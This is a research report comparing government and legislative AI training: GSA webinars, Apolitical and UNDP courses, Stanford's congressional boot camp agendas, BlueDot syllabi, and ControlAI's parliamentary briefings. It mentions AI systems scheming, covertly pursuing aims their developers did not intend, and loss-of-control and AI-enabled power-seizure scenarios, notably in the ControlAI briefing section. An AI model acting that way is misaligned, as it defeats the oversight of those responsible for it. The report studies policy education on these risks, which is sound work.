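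GSA has published two versions of a page for a programming competition. The competition teaches government employees to use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect AI systems to outside data and services, and then asks them to build a connection for their own agency. In July, GSA's *2026 Model Context Protocol Server and AI Agent Hackathon* (2026) invited staff to "help the government accelerate AI adoption". By November, GSA's *Model Context Protocol Server and AI Agent Government Hackathon* (2026) had replaced "AI" with "SI" almost everywhere, but the main heading still said "AI".

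The later page is more cautious. GSA limited participants to publicly available data and to sandboxes, which are test environments cut off from real services, and ruled out public deployment of what they built. It had already asked in July for a record of how they tested their work, but the later page describes that requirement in more detail and lists a session on governance. These changes make sense if an AI system might submit a false disability claim, so they belong under reliability and security. Neither version mentions severe harm. GSA could have made the changes at any time between July and November, so they may be unrelated to the new name.

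The community's description changed even less. In June, GSA's *AI Community of Practice* (2026) described the community's purpose as collaboration, "enhancing workforce capacity" and bringing AI into agencies' work. In October, GSA's *SI Community of Practice* (2026) used the same sentence with the new name.

The "super intelligence" label changed the vocabulary on these pages but not the risks that GSA teaches. It also makes future listings harder to search, because a researcher who looks for the term in federal course titles after September 2026 will find classes on connecting a chatbot to a database of research grants.

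### Large programmes outside the United States

Apolitical's Government AI Campus, one of the largest international programmes, is free for public servants and available in 11 languages. Apolitical's *The Government AI Campus in Action* (2025) describes four courses, with more than 62,000 learners from 125 countries by July 2025. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) teaches groups of 15 to 40 people. UNDP's *AI for Government* divides its material by an official's role as a regulator, a user or an "enabler", who builds partnerships and skills.

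| Course or part of a course | Main subject | Frontier or catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Apolitical: Understand How AI Impacts You and Your Government | General background | Absent |
| Apolitical: AI Leadership in Government | Use and productivity | Absent |
| Apolitical: AI Fundamentals for Public Servants | General background | Absent |
| Apolitical: AI and the Future of Healthcare Systems | Wider social and economic effects | Absent |
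| UNDP: "As a Regulator" | Bias, privacy and rights | Absent |
| UNDP: "As a User" | Use and productivity | Absent |
| UNDP: "As an Enabler" | Use and productivity | Absent |

Apolitical's course descriptions are only a few lines long, and three of the four list some kind of risk or challenge among their topics, so the lessons could cover severe harm. Meera Alshamsi, a data specialist in the United Arab Emirates government who took the introductory course, told Apolitical that it taught her to start from a problem and then choose a tool. The course also used the example of Dubai's health service, which uses AI to detect diabetes.

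That introductory course has an unusually large audience because the Emirates made it compulsory for more than 54,000 federal employees. About half of those enrolled had finished it within two months. GSA's voluntary series had at most 14,000 registrations in its largest year. Even a brief mention of biological weapons in a compulsory course would reach more officials than a lecture about them in a typical webinar.

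Other governments have plans on a similar or larger scale. Apolitical mentions a British plan to train 400,000 civil servants in 2025 and a Kenyan centre that aims to reach 100,000 public servants in two years. Singapore had enrolled more than 60% of its officers in a basic course on data and AI. These figures show how ambitious the programmes are, but not which risks the courses cover.

The emphasis on everyday use therefore extends beyond the United States, but the programmes aren't fully independent evidence of a worldwide pattern. Apolitical's "AI Fundamentals" uses lectures from Stanford, which also taught much of the GSA series, so some of the similarity comes from their shared source. UNDP's course seems to have originated separately, in the agency's Chief Digital Office, and it still has the same gap.

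### Users, buyers and officials who deal with developers

There is a good argument for teaching most of these people about everyday tools rather than virology. GSA aimed the 2023 series particularly at procurement staff, programme managers, budget specialists and people who build federal systems. Someone comparing bids for a document-search tool needs to know how to test it and what happens to the data.

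Many officials also use AI without any training. In Apolitical's July 2025 poll of 304 public servants, 82% used generative AI at work but only 25% had received training. The respondents belonged to an online network with a strong interest in AI, so the figures may not hold for civil servants in general. If a similar gap does exist more widely, training offices have an urgent reason to start with invented citations and leaked personal data, because those mistakes can already happen in daily work.

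Officials seem to prefer practical subjects too. Apolitical's event on using AI tools at work had 2,757 registrations, while one on lessons from AI regulation around the world had 845. Of the six topics in its published figures, the three on tools, speed and prompts accounted for nearly four-fifths of registrations. None of the six was about catastrophic risk, so the figures don't measure demand for that subject.

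If this argument fully explained the omission, courses for regulators should differ from courses for users. But the part of UNDP's course meant for regulators gives bias, transparency and accountability as examples of the challenges they face. Pathogens and cyberattacks can cross borders, so a regulator in a country without an AI laboratory may still have to prepare for them. This weakens one defence of the omission, which is that most regulators deal with companies that use imported AI because few countries have a developer of frontier models.

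In the United States, the argument fails most clearly for officials who deal with AI developers, and their number is growing. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity requiring agencies to expand their oversight of advanced AI systems, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reported that the order encourages developers to give the government access to new models for 30 days before release. Earlier drafts had asked for 90 days.

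A leadership track like GSA's is a natural fit for the generalists who would have to act on a worrying test result within those 30 days. The 2024 version would have taught them to audit an AI system and recognise exaggerated claims, which would help. But as far as the summaries show, it would not have covered why a model's skill in virology or its behaviour during a shutdown test might be alarming.

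The June order also offers early access to certain operators of critical infrastructure, some of which are public bodies, such as city water utilities. Employees of these public bodies could attend GSA's symposium that month and learn about prompts and procurement. State employees who administer California's Senate Bill 53, which puts duties on frontier developers, are likewise eligible for GSA's course on agentic systems if they have the engineering background.

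Defence staff are another exception. The AI Training Act doesn't cover the Department of Defense, but GSA accepted registrations from military email addresses and offered a class on buying AI for national security. These staff may have to defend against an AI-run attack or a new weapon, so "they only use the tools" is a poor reason not to teach them about catastrophic misuse, though their own departments may do so in classified courses.

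Even procurement staff have some influence over developers. GSA has negotiated agreements that let agencies buy leading AI products quickly, which makes the government a large customer of the companies that build frontier models. Buyers could request a model's safety test results or ask to be told promptly about serious incidents. Teaching them to do so would add perhaps an hour to a seven-hour acquisition track.

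GSA publishes how many organisations registered but not how many attendees wrote policy, oversaw developers or worked on national security. Apolitical estimates that nearly a quarter of the more than 10,000 people in its online community are senior leaders and policymakers. If GSA's audience were roughly similar, a few thousand of its 2024 registrations would have come from people with some say over policy.

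## What the agendas for legislators and their staff show

Every August since 2022, Stanford HAI has brought congressional staff to California for three days of classes about AI. The audience is similar each year, so the agendas of this Congressional Boot Camp show how the institute's choice of subjects has changed since before the release of ChatGPT. The programmes for 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2026 contain 73 sessions in total. No session description names catastrophic misuse, loss of control or any other way AI could cause harm on a very large scale, though seven are broad enough that a lecturer could have covered such harm.

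The groups at Stanford's AI boot camp are small. According to LegiStorm's *Stanford's AI boot camp continues to welcome congressional staffers* (2024), 24 people attended in 2022, 32 in 2023 and 27 in 2024. The 2024 group included 13 Republican and 13 Democratic staff. The 2026 programme has 24 biographies.

Some participants have considerable influence. Representative Jay Obernolte, the former AI task force chairman, sent his legislative director in 2022 and a senior legislative assistant in 2026. Stanford HAI (2025) listed a House intelligence committee staff member among the 2025 participants. But many participants are not AI specialists, so a programme for them has to be broad. Only 11 of the 24 biographies that Stanford HAI printed in 2026 mention AI.

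### Sessions by subject

The counts below include classes, laboratory visits, and dinners or evening talks with a published subject. They leave out welcomes, morning debriefs, receptions and closing dinners without a topic. A crisis simulation that ran in two parts counts once. Two rows fall outside the six risk categories. General background has the same meaning as in the table of federal classes, and general law and regulation covers sessions on how governments regulate AI.

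| Main subject | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General background | 4 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| General law and regulation | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Use and productivity | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reliability and security of deployed systems | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bias, privacy and rights | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wider social and economic effects | 9 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| Strategic competition | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
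| Frontier and catastrophic risk | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 18 | 17 | 18 | 20 |

The next table grades the same sessions.

| Frontier or catastrophic risk | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Implicit | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Absent | 17 | 15 | 16 | 18 | 66 |

Some sessions could be classified differently. The 2026 class on AI agents is under general background because it starts with how the technology works, but it also covers jobs and the economy. A dinner on AI and democracy, held in 2022, 2023 and 2024, is under wider social effects, though its description also covers surveillance by authoritarian states. Moving these sessions to the other topics they cover would still leave the row for frontier and catastrophic risk at zero.

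The boot camp differs from the federal webinars mainly in that it covers more topics. More than half of Stanford's sessions deal with social effects and strategic competition, which GSA left out, so congressional staff heard much more about what AI might do outside a government office. The descriptions still don't mention the most serious harms, so a narrow focus on office work can't be the whole reason they were left out.

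Strategic competition took up a larger share of the hours than of the sessions. In 2023, its two sessions filled four of about 20 hours, because the simulation lasted three hours. In 2026, its sessions filled three of nearly 24 hours, including an hour and a half over dinner.

The tables have no column for 2025. The event page from Stanford HAI (2025) links to an agenda for each day, but its general description repeats the 2023 text, including the mention of a three-hour crisis simulation. That description is therefore weak evidence that the simulation ran again. A House travel filing by Stanford HAI (2025) includes the final syllabus, which would allow a count for that year. Stanford HAI probably adapted the 2026 booklet from the 2025 one, so some subjects that look new in 2026 may have first appeared in 2025.

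### The class on mitigating risk

All four programmes include a one-hour session called "Mitigating Risk: Implementing Safe and Robust AI". Its description, which GSA also used for its 2023 webinar, has barely changed since Stanford HAI printed it in August 2022. It covers driverless vehicles, biased inputs and how developers decide what level of risk is acceptable.

The lecturers' backgrounds fit the text. Mykel Kochenderfer, an aeronautics professor whose early work led to a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, is on the programme for this class in 2022, 2023 and 2026. In 2022 he is listed with Anthony Corso, then executive director of the Stanford Center for AI Safety. Corso's biography describes research on making autonomous systems for aviation verifiably reliable, though he may well have been interested in catastrophic risk too.

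In an hour with people who work on preventing deadly accidents, staff might learn how engineers choose and test for a tolerable failure rate, and why rare conditions cause so much trouble. These lessons apply to much of the AI that Congress will have to regulate, including medical devices and cars.

The aviation approach applies less well to catastrophic misuse, where the model does what its user wants and the user causes the harm. Someone who had learned only that approach might ask a developer how often its model gives wrong answers about virology, even though correct answers would be more worrying.

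The grade here is "absent", as it was for GSA's "AI Safety & Robustness", because the problems in the description are ordinary faults in a purpose-built system. A more generous grader could choose "implicit", since faulty software in an airliner might kill hundreds of people. Grading all four classes as implicit would raise the upper bound from seven sessions to 11.

### Subjects that came and went

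Most of the other changes were between 2023 and 2026, and several had begun by 2024. All four agendas include data, health care, education, work, government use of AI and the role of business. The table shows the other main subjects.

| Subject of a session | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basics of foundation models | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Deepfakes and disinformation | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
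| AI and climate change | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI and democracy | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Competition with China | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Taiwan crisis simulation | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Intelligence and national security | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chips and computing power | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Robotics | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Energy supply for AI | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientific discovery | No | No | No | Yes |
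| AI agents | No | No | No | Yes |

The 2023 programme emphasised how AI might affect society. Stanford HAI (2023) scheduled classes on deepfakes, climate change and addiction to digital media, a dinner on democracy and a class called "The China Challenge". By 2026, more of the programme covered what the United States needs to build and use AI, with sessions on chips, electricity and robots, and a dinner on "The New American Industrial Era" with Nvidia's chief executive.

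The organisers' letters of welcome changed in a similar way. In 2022 they wrote about AI serving "the collective needs of humanity" and mentioned disinformation, bias and discrimination among the week's subjects. In 2026 they described "a great sense of urgency to accelerate frontier research and real-world applications", and discussions in Washington about how to keep the American lead. They also argued that lasting leadership depends on public money for academic research, which a university has an interest in securing.

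The change was smaller than the new titles suggest. The 2026 class "AI and National Security: Strategic Competition Lessons for the United States" has almost the same description as a 2024 class on intelligence, covering American espionage and how AI could strengthen it. None of the 2026 session descriptions mentions China, although in 2022 and 2023 a whole class was about China. The speakers very likely discussed China anyway, since one of them, Colin Kahl, had overseen a national defence strategy centred on it. Still, strategic competition was at least as prominent in 2023 as in 2026.

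Similarly, the energy class's description reuses sentences from the earlier climate class about AI's environmental impact and heavy use of computing power, but it omits the part about using AI to cut emissions or prepare for extreme weather. The session on chips was on the agenda two years earlier, when Stanford HAI's *2024 Congressional Bootcamp* (2024) listed the "strategic importance" of computing power for national competitiveness as a topic.

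Deepfakes and climate change disappeared from Stanford HAI's agenda after the White House asked NIST to remove misinformation and climate change from its guide to AI risk. Stanford HAI may have adapted to the new politics, but it had other reasons to change the programme. Data centres' demand for electricity had become a pressing question for legislators, and staff who had followed AI since 2022 no longer needed an introduction to deepfakes. The agendas alone don't show which of these reasons explain the change.

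The loss of the class on foundation models is more surprising, because its description was one of the few broad enough to cover severe harm. The introductory class on basic concepts, "Mapping the AI Landscape", is also gone. The 2026 classes covered the chips, data and power that go into frontier models, but none was mainly about how the models work.

### The Taiwan simulation

The simulation was the longest session in the series and the hardest to grade. In 2023, participants acted as the National Security Council, the president's main forum for security decisions, during a crisis in the Taiwan Strait "involving the potential deployment of AI for national security purposes". They received a briefing, worked through a first phase, discussed it over lunch and then worked through a second. The 2024 agenda describes the simulation in the same words.

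A war over Taiwan could kill very large numbers of people, but the session counts as catastrophic AI risk only if AI contributed to the danger. The published description would fit a hypothetical exercise in which an AI warning system misread a missile test and pushed two nuclear powers closer to war. It would also fit one in which participants decided whether to trust an AI summary of intercepted messages, so the grade is implicit.

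A news report quoted in the blog post *UAE taps new help to gin up good press* (2023) gave a slightly different account of the exercise, in which participants "had to use AI to respond to a national security threat in Taiwan". This favours a milder reading, with AI mainly a tool for handling the crisis rather than its cause, but one clause in a short article is weak evidence about a three-hour exercise. People may also remember decisions they had to make in a role better than a lecture, so the simulation's removal could matter more than the loss of a single line in the table suggests.

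### AI agents and "delegation of control"

The 2026 class "Agents on the Rise: Exploring Agentic AI", the last before the closing talk, comes closest to covering loss of control. Its description starts with AI that makes travel arrangements and orders prescription refills, then lists concerns about "labor disruption, security vulnerabilities, and delegation of control".

Delegation of control is much milder than loss of control. A traveller who lets an agent book a flight has delegated a task but can usually cancel the booking. Delegation could lead to loss of control if people gave agents access to many important systems and stopped checking what they did. A lecturer could naturally have made that connection in an hour on agents, or could have spent the hour on problems such as an assistant ordering the wrong medicine, so the class is implicit.

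The people running the session could have taken it in either direction. Alex Pentland works on digital platforms and society, and Diyi Yang works on the social side of language technology. The moderator, Andy Zhang, had led development of Cybench, a test of how well AI agents carry out cyberattacks and other security tasks, so he was well placed to ask what an agent with those skills could do to a hospital or a power company.

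The other implicit session in 2026 was "The Governance of AI". The 2023 version of this class listed transparency, accountability and inclusivity as its main considerations. Stanford HAI's *2024 Congressional Boot Camp* (2024) listed transparency, copyright and privacy as examples. The 2026 description dropped these lists and added institutes that help governments evaluate AI and laws that "place guardrails around model development".

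Both additions lead fairly directly to frontier risk, since CAISI is an institute of this kind and California's Senate Bill 53 is such a law. A lecturer would find it somewhat hard to describe either without dwelling on the harms it is meant to prevent. Rob Reich, one of the three speakers, was a senior adviser to CAISI's predecessor, the U.S. AI Safety Institute, in 2024–25.

Both 2023 and 2026 had two implicit sessions, but the 2026 pair is more closely connected to frontier AI. The subject could have come up in 2023 under unspecified "unexpected consequences" or a military crisis, and in 2026 under the control of autonomous systems or government testing of models. The change is small, and the booklet still did not explain why governments test these models.

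Stanford HAI could have introduced the risk of AI helping someone design a pathogen in two classes it already taught in 2026. The class on scientific discovery covers AI that predicts protein structures and speeds up experiments. Its description mentions only benefits, though some of the same knowledge could help someone design a pathogen. The risks in the health care class concern medical devices, liability and clinicians' responsibility. An engineered outbreak would also be a health emergency, and at least one participant that year handled health legislation full time. Ten minutes in either class would have been enough to introduce the subject without displacing anything else on the agenda.

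### What speakers may have told the staff

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, spoke at the boot camp in 2022 and 2023, both times on a panel about the technology industry. The published subjects were Silicon Valley's "innovation ecosystem", how to run a successful company and how to keep business practices ethical. Anthropic says the danger of advanced AI is a main reason it exists, so Clark was an obvious person to raise severe risk whatever the agenda covered. The 2023 panel lasted an hour and also included an ethicist from Meta, a venture capitalist, a computer scientist and the moderator.

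*Stanford hosts an intensive AI boot camp for congressional staffers* records one remark by Clark. When asked about AI companies' duties before the 2024 election, he suggested that the FBI or intelligence agencies brief companies on election manipulation so that they could spot warning signs early. The article appears to be a machine-made rewrite of a news story, so its wording is unreliable. If it is roughly right, Clark was discussing a serious but familiar risk. He may have talked about weapons or loss of control in the rest of the hour.

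Other press coverage matches the syllabus. Tech Brew's *Hill staffers get schooled on AI* (2023) describes three days of sessions on topics from the basics of foundation models and deepfakes to China. The news report quoted in the blog post also mentions education, health care and the simulation, and describes the final panel as a discussion of industry's role in shaping AI policy. None of these accounts mentions a discussion of catastrophe. Prominent researchers had warned of human extinction from AI only a few months earlier, so a reporter would have had good reason to mention one. But each account covers about 20 hours in a few paragraphs, and the reporter could easily have missed a conversation at lunch.

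Later programmes also had speakers who could have raised the subject. In 2026 the panel on business included Andy Song of Google DeepMind, who works on the strategy and governance of frontier AI. Azalia Mirhoseini, who studies AI models that improve themselves and once worked at Anthropic, spoke about chips. Yejin Choi, one of the national security speakers, has AI safety among her research interests. Emma Brunskill, whose laboratory belongs to a Stanford group on AI safety, was invited to talk about classrooms. The institute could evidently find people who knew the field easily, but it invited most of them to speak about other subjects.

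The pages for the 2023 event (Stanford HAI, 2023) and the 2025 event link to recordings. Transcribing the panels would show how often speakers brought up severe harm and how long they spent on it, which would be far better evidence than the descriptions. For now, the 73 descriptions show what Stanford HAI planned to teach, and the scattered press reports give no sign that the speakers departed from it.

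### Other courses for congressional staff

In July 2024, Johns Hopkins University held a session in Washington for about 50 congressional staff, nearly twice as many as went to Stanford the following month. It covered AI in government, national security and ethics, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Boot Camps Offer to Help Congress Navigate New Technology* (2024). Princeton had held similar sessions for congressional and federal agency staff in May and June. Universities told Bloomberg Law that they were well placed to help lawmakers understand AI's power and set limits on it.

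These subjects are too broad to grade with confidence. The national security session could have included AI and biological weapons, which Johns Hopkins had the expertise to teach because it has a well-known centre for health security. But the session could also have been about drones, intelligence or the race with China. At most, it counts as implicit coverage of catastrophic risk.

That winter, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, ran a longer course called *Tech Policy 202* (2024), a seminar series for congressional and executive branch staff from late January to mid-March. ITIF advertised a "deep dive" into how AI is reshaping the world and creating "public policy challenges and opportunities", with time to debate the issues with its analysts and other experts. Over six weeks, staff could read and come back with questions, which three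 crowded days at Stanford don't allow. The course description is too general to show whether severe risk was covered.

Staff also learn about AI by visiting the companies that build or sell it. In *Congressional Staff Mingled With AI Giants Over Summer Break*, Moore (2025) used House and Senate disclosures to document sponsored trips in August 2025, the same month as that year's boot camp. The trips included conferences and company tours with Google, Meta, Palantir and SpaceX. Moore points out that these trips let lobbyists and executives make their industry's case directly to the people who work on legislation. A company could use a tour to explain its tests for dangerous capabilities or to argue against new rules, and the public would probably learn only that the trip took place.

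Groups that campaign on severe risk hold their own briefings for congressional offices, so a staff member may have learned about loss of control from one of them and about chips and electricity from Stanford. All of these programmes served the American Congress, and parliaments elsewhere may make different choices.

### The Senate's AI Insight Forums

Senators themselves had at least one session on the subject. In the autumn of 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, began the AI Insight Forums, a series of meetings where invited experts discussed AI with senators. Tech Brew had described the plan in August as a way to build AI knowledge, like the boot camp.

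One forum was about risk, alignment and "doomsday scenarios". Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend, and failures of alignment are central to many arguments about loss of control. The forum counts as explicit coverage because of its title, but no session in the four boot camp programmes qualifies as explicit.

However, a discussion among experts is less structured than a class, and a senator who didn't know the basics might have found it hard to follow.

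In May 2024 the Senate's AI working group published *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, a roadmap for legislation. Its introduction begins with AI's benefits for science, medicine, agriculture and the economy. It then turns to potential risks, including changes to the workforce, questions about how existing laws apply and shifts in national security.

Schumer's 2023 forum on "doomsday scenarios" shows that he treated catastrophic risk as a proper subject for senators. This makes it less likely that the boot camp's organisers left the topic out because they thought it too speculative or divisive for legislative staff.

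## What courses and briefings centred on frontier risk teach

Some non-profit organisations teach mainly about severe AI risk. BlueDot Impact covers it in courses that can last several weeks, and the campaign group ControlAI gives legislators briefings of about 45 minutes. Both reach far fewer people than the webinars and online courses for civil servants, but some of the people they reach can introduce a bill or question a minister.

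### BlueDot's course, unit by unit

BlueDot Impact, founded in 2022 and based in London, runs free online courses on AI safety, AI governance and biosecurity. The course closest to policy work takes about 40 hours over six days or six weeks, according to BlueDot Impact's *Frontier AI Governance*. Each of the six units has four to five hours of reading and exercises, followed by a two-hour discussion in a small group. By comparison, GSA's whole leadership track in 2024 took six hours.

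BlueDot designed the course for people who want to influence how frontier AI is governed, including engineers, people considering a career in the field, and professionals in policy, law, diplomacy and national security. Officials are only part of this audience, and it is unclear how many enrol.

The table below sorts the units in BlueDot Impact's June 2026 outline. The grades are based on the titles of lessons and assigned readings, and on the content of one reading, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A long reading list is more likely to mention catastrophe than a short GSA summary, so the comparison somewhat favours BlueDot.

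| Unit | What students study | Main subject | Frontier or catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. State of Play at the Frontier | How to judge claims about what AI can do | General background | Implicit |
| 2. Power, Windows, and Dependencies | Companies' safety policies, and the positions of China and Britain | General law and regulation | Explicit |
| 3. The Proposal Landscape | Rival plans for governing AI | General law and regulation | Implicit |
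| 4. Race Conditions, Power Concentration and Governance in the Limit | Very rapid AI progress, seizure of power and existential risk | Frontier and catastrophic risk | Explicit |
| 5. Contested Questions in AI Governance | Whether to slow AI development or restrict the release of models | Frontier and catastrophic risk | Explicit |
| 6. Finding Your Leverage Point | Careers, fellowships and programmes | Outside the six categories | Absent |

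Under these rules, only two of the six units are mainly about frontier and catastrophic risk, fewer than one might expect from a specialist course. But the rules are strict, and a more generous grader would also count the first and third units, which teach tests and policies that people developed largely because they were worried about severe harm. The GSA series and the boot camp agendas had nothing in this category.

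BlueDot Impact's *Unit 1* starts with an essay on "takeoff speeds", meaning how quickly AI might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Students then read about evaluations, the tests that show what a model can do. One of these readings is called "When is a capability truly worrying?" Another lesson uses work by METR, a research group that tests frontier models, on the length of tasks that AI can complete. A further lesson covers system cards, the documents in which developers publish test results for a new model. An official with 30 days to respond to a worrying test result would probably find this unit more useful than any other.

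In BlueDot Impact's *Unit 3*, students compare strategies for governing AI. One lesson pairs a paper on computing power with a proposal for private governance of frontier AI. Computing power matters because training a frontier model takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which a government could count or restrict. Students then do an exercise in which they debate with themselves how AI should be governed.

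The fourth unit contains the most alarming material. BlueDot Impact's *Unit 4* lists two hours and twenty minutes of reading, made up of four texts about small groups using AI to seize power and about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up AI research so much that progress becomes extremely fast. Another lesson, lasting an hour and twenty minutes, includes a text on existential risk from artificial superintelligence. The unit also has a one-hour exercise on governing during such rapid AI progress.

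BlueDot Impact's *Unit 5* includes readings on both sides of the debate over slowing AI development, among them a proposed international agreement to prevent the "premature creation" of superintelligence and an essay titled "AI Pause Will Likely Backfire". Students also read about open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Developers can't recall such a model if someone finds a dangerous use for it.

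In August 2026 BlueDot Impact still marked three of the unit's five questions as work in progress. One of those three was about "catastrophic dual-use capabilities", the only lesson title in the course that comes close to mentioning catastrophic misuse. The outline was therefore much more developed on superintelligence than on weapons. BlueDot covers biological weapons in a separate 30-hour biosecurity course, which includes AI-enabled attacks and requires no background in biology.

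None of the lesson titles in *Frontier AI Governance* is about procurement, discrimination law, privacy or the everyday use of AI tools. BlueDot tells applicants that the course does not cover corporate compliance or internal policies on using AI. A graduate might be able to explain the case for restricting open-weight models but not know what to put in a contract for a benefits chatbot. The course and GSA's 2024 series overlap mainly on testing, which GSA taught in its classes on benchmarks and auditing.

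### How the syllabus has changed since 2023

The first unit on risk in BlueDot Impact's *AI Governance (2023)* was called "Introduction to potential catastrophic risks from AI". A copy of that year's reading list, *AI Governance (Q3 2023 Cohort)*, includes a compilation on why advanced AI with the wrong goals might cause a catastrophe. The next version, *AI Governance (2024-2025)*, replaced the unit with "The Promise and Perils of AI".

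The newer unit covered a wider range of opinion. Its seven core readings, listed in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 2*, included a paper on the future risks of frontier AI, an optimistic essay called "Machines of Loving Grace" and an argument that transformative AI is very hard to achieve. The 22 optional readings included two texts about present-day harm, one on men wrongly arrested because of AI and one on the dangers of large language models. In a later unit on existing regulation, BlueDot also made summaries of the EU's AI Act and UNESCO's ethics recommendation optional.

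By 2026 the word "catastrophic" no longer appeared in the unit titles, but the material on superintelligence and coups was at least as dramatic as what it replaced. BlueDot also includes readings on AI-enabled coups in *AGI Strategy*, its course on artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that could match people at most mental tasks. So although governments spoke less about AI safety after 2023, BlueDot doesn't seem to have softened what it taught.

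Nie's *AI Governance* is a set of slides for a 2024 course, based on BlueDot's 2023 curriculum, at Sciences Po, a French university known for training public officials. In August 2025 an online library for staff of Britain's National Health Service added BlueDot Impact's course *AI Governance for Policy Makers* (2025), which covers how to "reduce extreme risks". This is a rare case of a public-sector training catalogue describing severe risk explicitly. However, the listing had no ratings and doesn't show whether anyone took the course.

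A syllabus from ILINA, which runs a seminar on AI safety governance, also begins with the possibility of catastrophe. It covers recent policies, voluntary commitments, standards and laws, as well as what fairness requires in AI safety. ILINA did not write it specifically for officials.

Some graduates of these courses work in or near government. BlueDot's list of places where its alumni work includes the European Commission, Britain's AI Security Institute and the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technical experts in American government offices. BlueDot doesn't say how many alumni work at each, and the list doesn't show what Horizon teaches its own fellows.

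### The International AI Safety Report as a teaching text

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio and colleagues would suit a general class for officials better than most of BlueDot's readings, because it covers ordinary harms as well as catastrophic ones. It also groups risks by cause, so a lecturer could move from invented citations to loss of control, which are both malfunctions, or from online scams to biological weapons, which both involve malicious use.

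The report is also useful for teaching how to handle uncertainty. Bengio and colleagues set out the objections to the virology scores and both sides of the dispute over loss of control. Working through those passages would give an official some practice at judging what the evidence proves, which matters more for policy than remembering a score. A lecturer in late 2026 would have to add newer evidence about AI agents.

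BlueDot assigns the report's extended summary for policymakers in the second unit of its 2026 course, alongside readings on companies' safety policies and on how China views AI risk. ControlAI has cited the 2025 edition to legislators as one of several authorities that acknowledge the risk of losing control of AI. Both uses reach policy audiences, but neither is part of a government's own training course.

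### Briefing British parliamentarians

ControlAI campaigns to prevent human extinction from superintelligence. Leticia García Martínez, who leads its work with the British Parliament, has published two accounts of her meetings there. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) covers late 2024 to mid-May 2025, and *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* extends the account to February 2026. By then she had given 140 introductory briefings, 126 to parliamentarians and 14 only to their staff. Members of the House of Commons made up 42% of the sample and members of the House of Lords 35%, with most of the rest from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

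All these figures come from the campaign, and García Martínez was describing the results of her own work. Her accounts are still unusually detailed, and she is candid in them about mistakes and slow progress.

Most members knew little about AI before the meetings. She estimated that 80–85% of the parliamentarians in the first group were only somewhat familiar with it, usually from occasionally using a chatbot for simple tasks such as help with a speech. One staff member told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" MPs typically have three to five staff, many of whom work mainly on constituency problems, so few offices have anyone with time to study AI.

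Nobody tested what the members knew, so the percentage is an impression, and it may be too low or too high for Parliament as a whole. Members who agree to a meeting about AI are probably more interested in it than their colleagues, but a campaigner also has a reason to conclude that legislators need briefing.

García Martínez says she starts with other people's authority because people are likely to disbelieve a stranger who says AI could cause extinction. She shows members a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and then its signatories, who include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. She then explains that AI is "grown, not built". Developers train a model on huge amounts of data instead of writing its behaviour line by line, and they understand little of what happens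 inside it. She uses a study of scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend, as evidence for loss of control.

She argues for regulation by analogy with other dangerous industries. Engineers have to show that a bridge can bear several times its expected load, and drug companies have to test a medicine before selling it, so AI developers should also have to demonstrate safety first. As she points out, an opponent could reply that AI isn't similar enough to those industries or that their rules are already too strict. A third difficulty is that researchers disagree about how to test for loss of control, whereas engineers know how to calculate the load on a bridge. That disagreement could be a reason to delay the most powerful systems, or to doubt that a safety test written into law would work.

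Some members resisted. One argued that a company's board would stop an AI project that posed unacceptable risks. Others suspected that technology executives exaggerate the danger to attract investment. García Martínez answers that Hinton left Google to speak out and that some employees risked valuable shares to do the same. Her reply makes it less likely that the warnings are insincere, but it doesn't show that they are correct.

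The main talking points she has published are about extinction and loss of control. They omit biological weapons, which a sceptical member might find easier to take seriously, and the experts who doubt that loss of control will happen. A member who heard only this briefing would learn a lot about the subject but hear only one side of it. BlueDot's students, by contrast, read an essay against a pause.

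### What the parliamentarians did next

One in three lawmakers in the first group agreed to support ControlAI's public statement. More than 100 parliamentarians had done so by February 2026. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an outside assessment that relies partly on the campaign's figures, puts the number at 125 by 5 May. García Martínez treats a signature as a sign that the lawmaker understands the problem and cares about it.

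A member could sign the statement because it calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems, while being unsure about extinction. Its sentence on extinction says only that Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads have called the risk a global priority, which is true whether or not the signatory agrees. The statement also describes superintelligence as a threat to national and global security. But the campaign did not hide the subject, and staff and MPs had predicted that nobody would sign a text containing the word "extinction".

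MPs also called for a prohibition on superintelligence in debates and newspaper articles in December 2025, and the House of Lords debated the threat twice the following month. The outside assessment lists a cross-party amendment to a government bill during this period as well. In *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report*, Andrea Miotti claims that the group's work led to hearings in the Canadian Parliament too, where he and a ControlAI colleague were among the witnesses.

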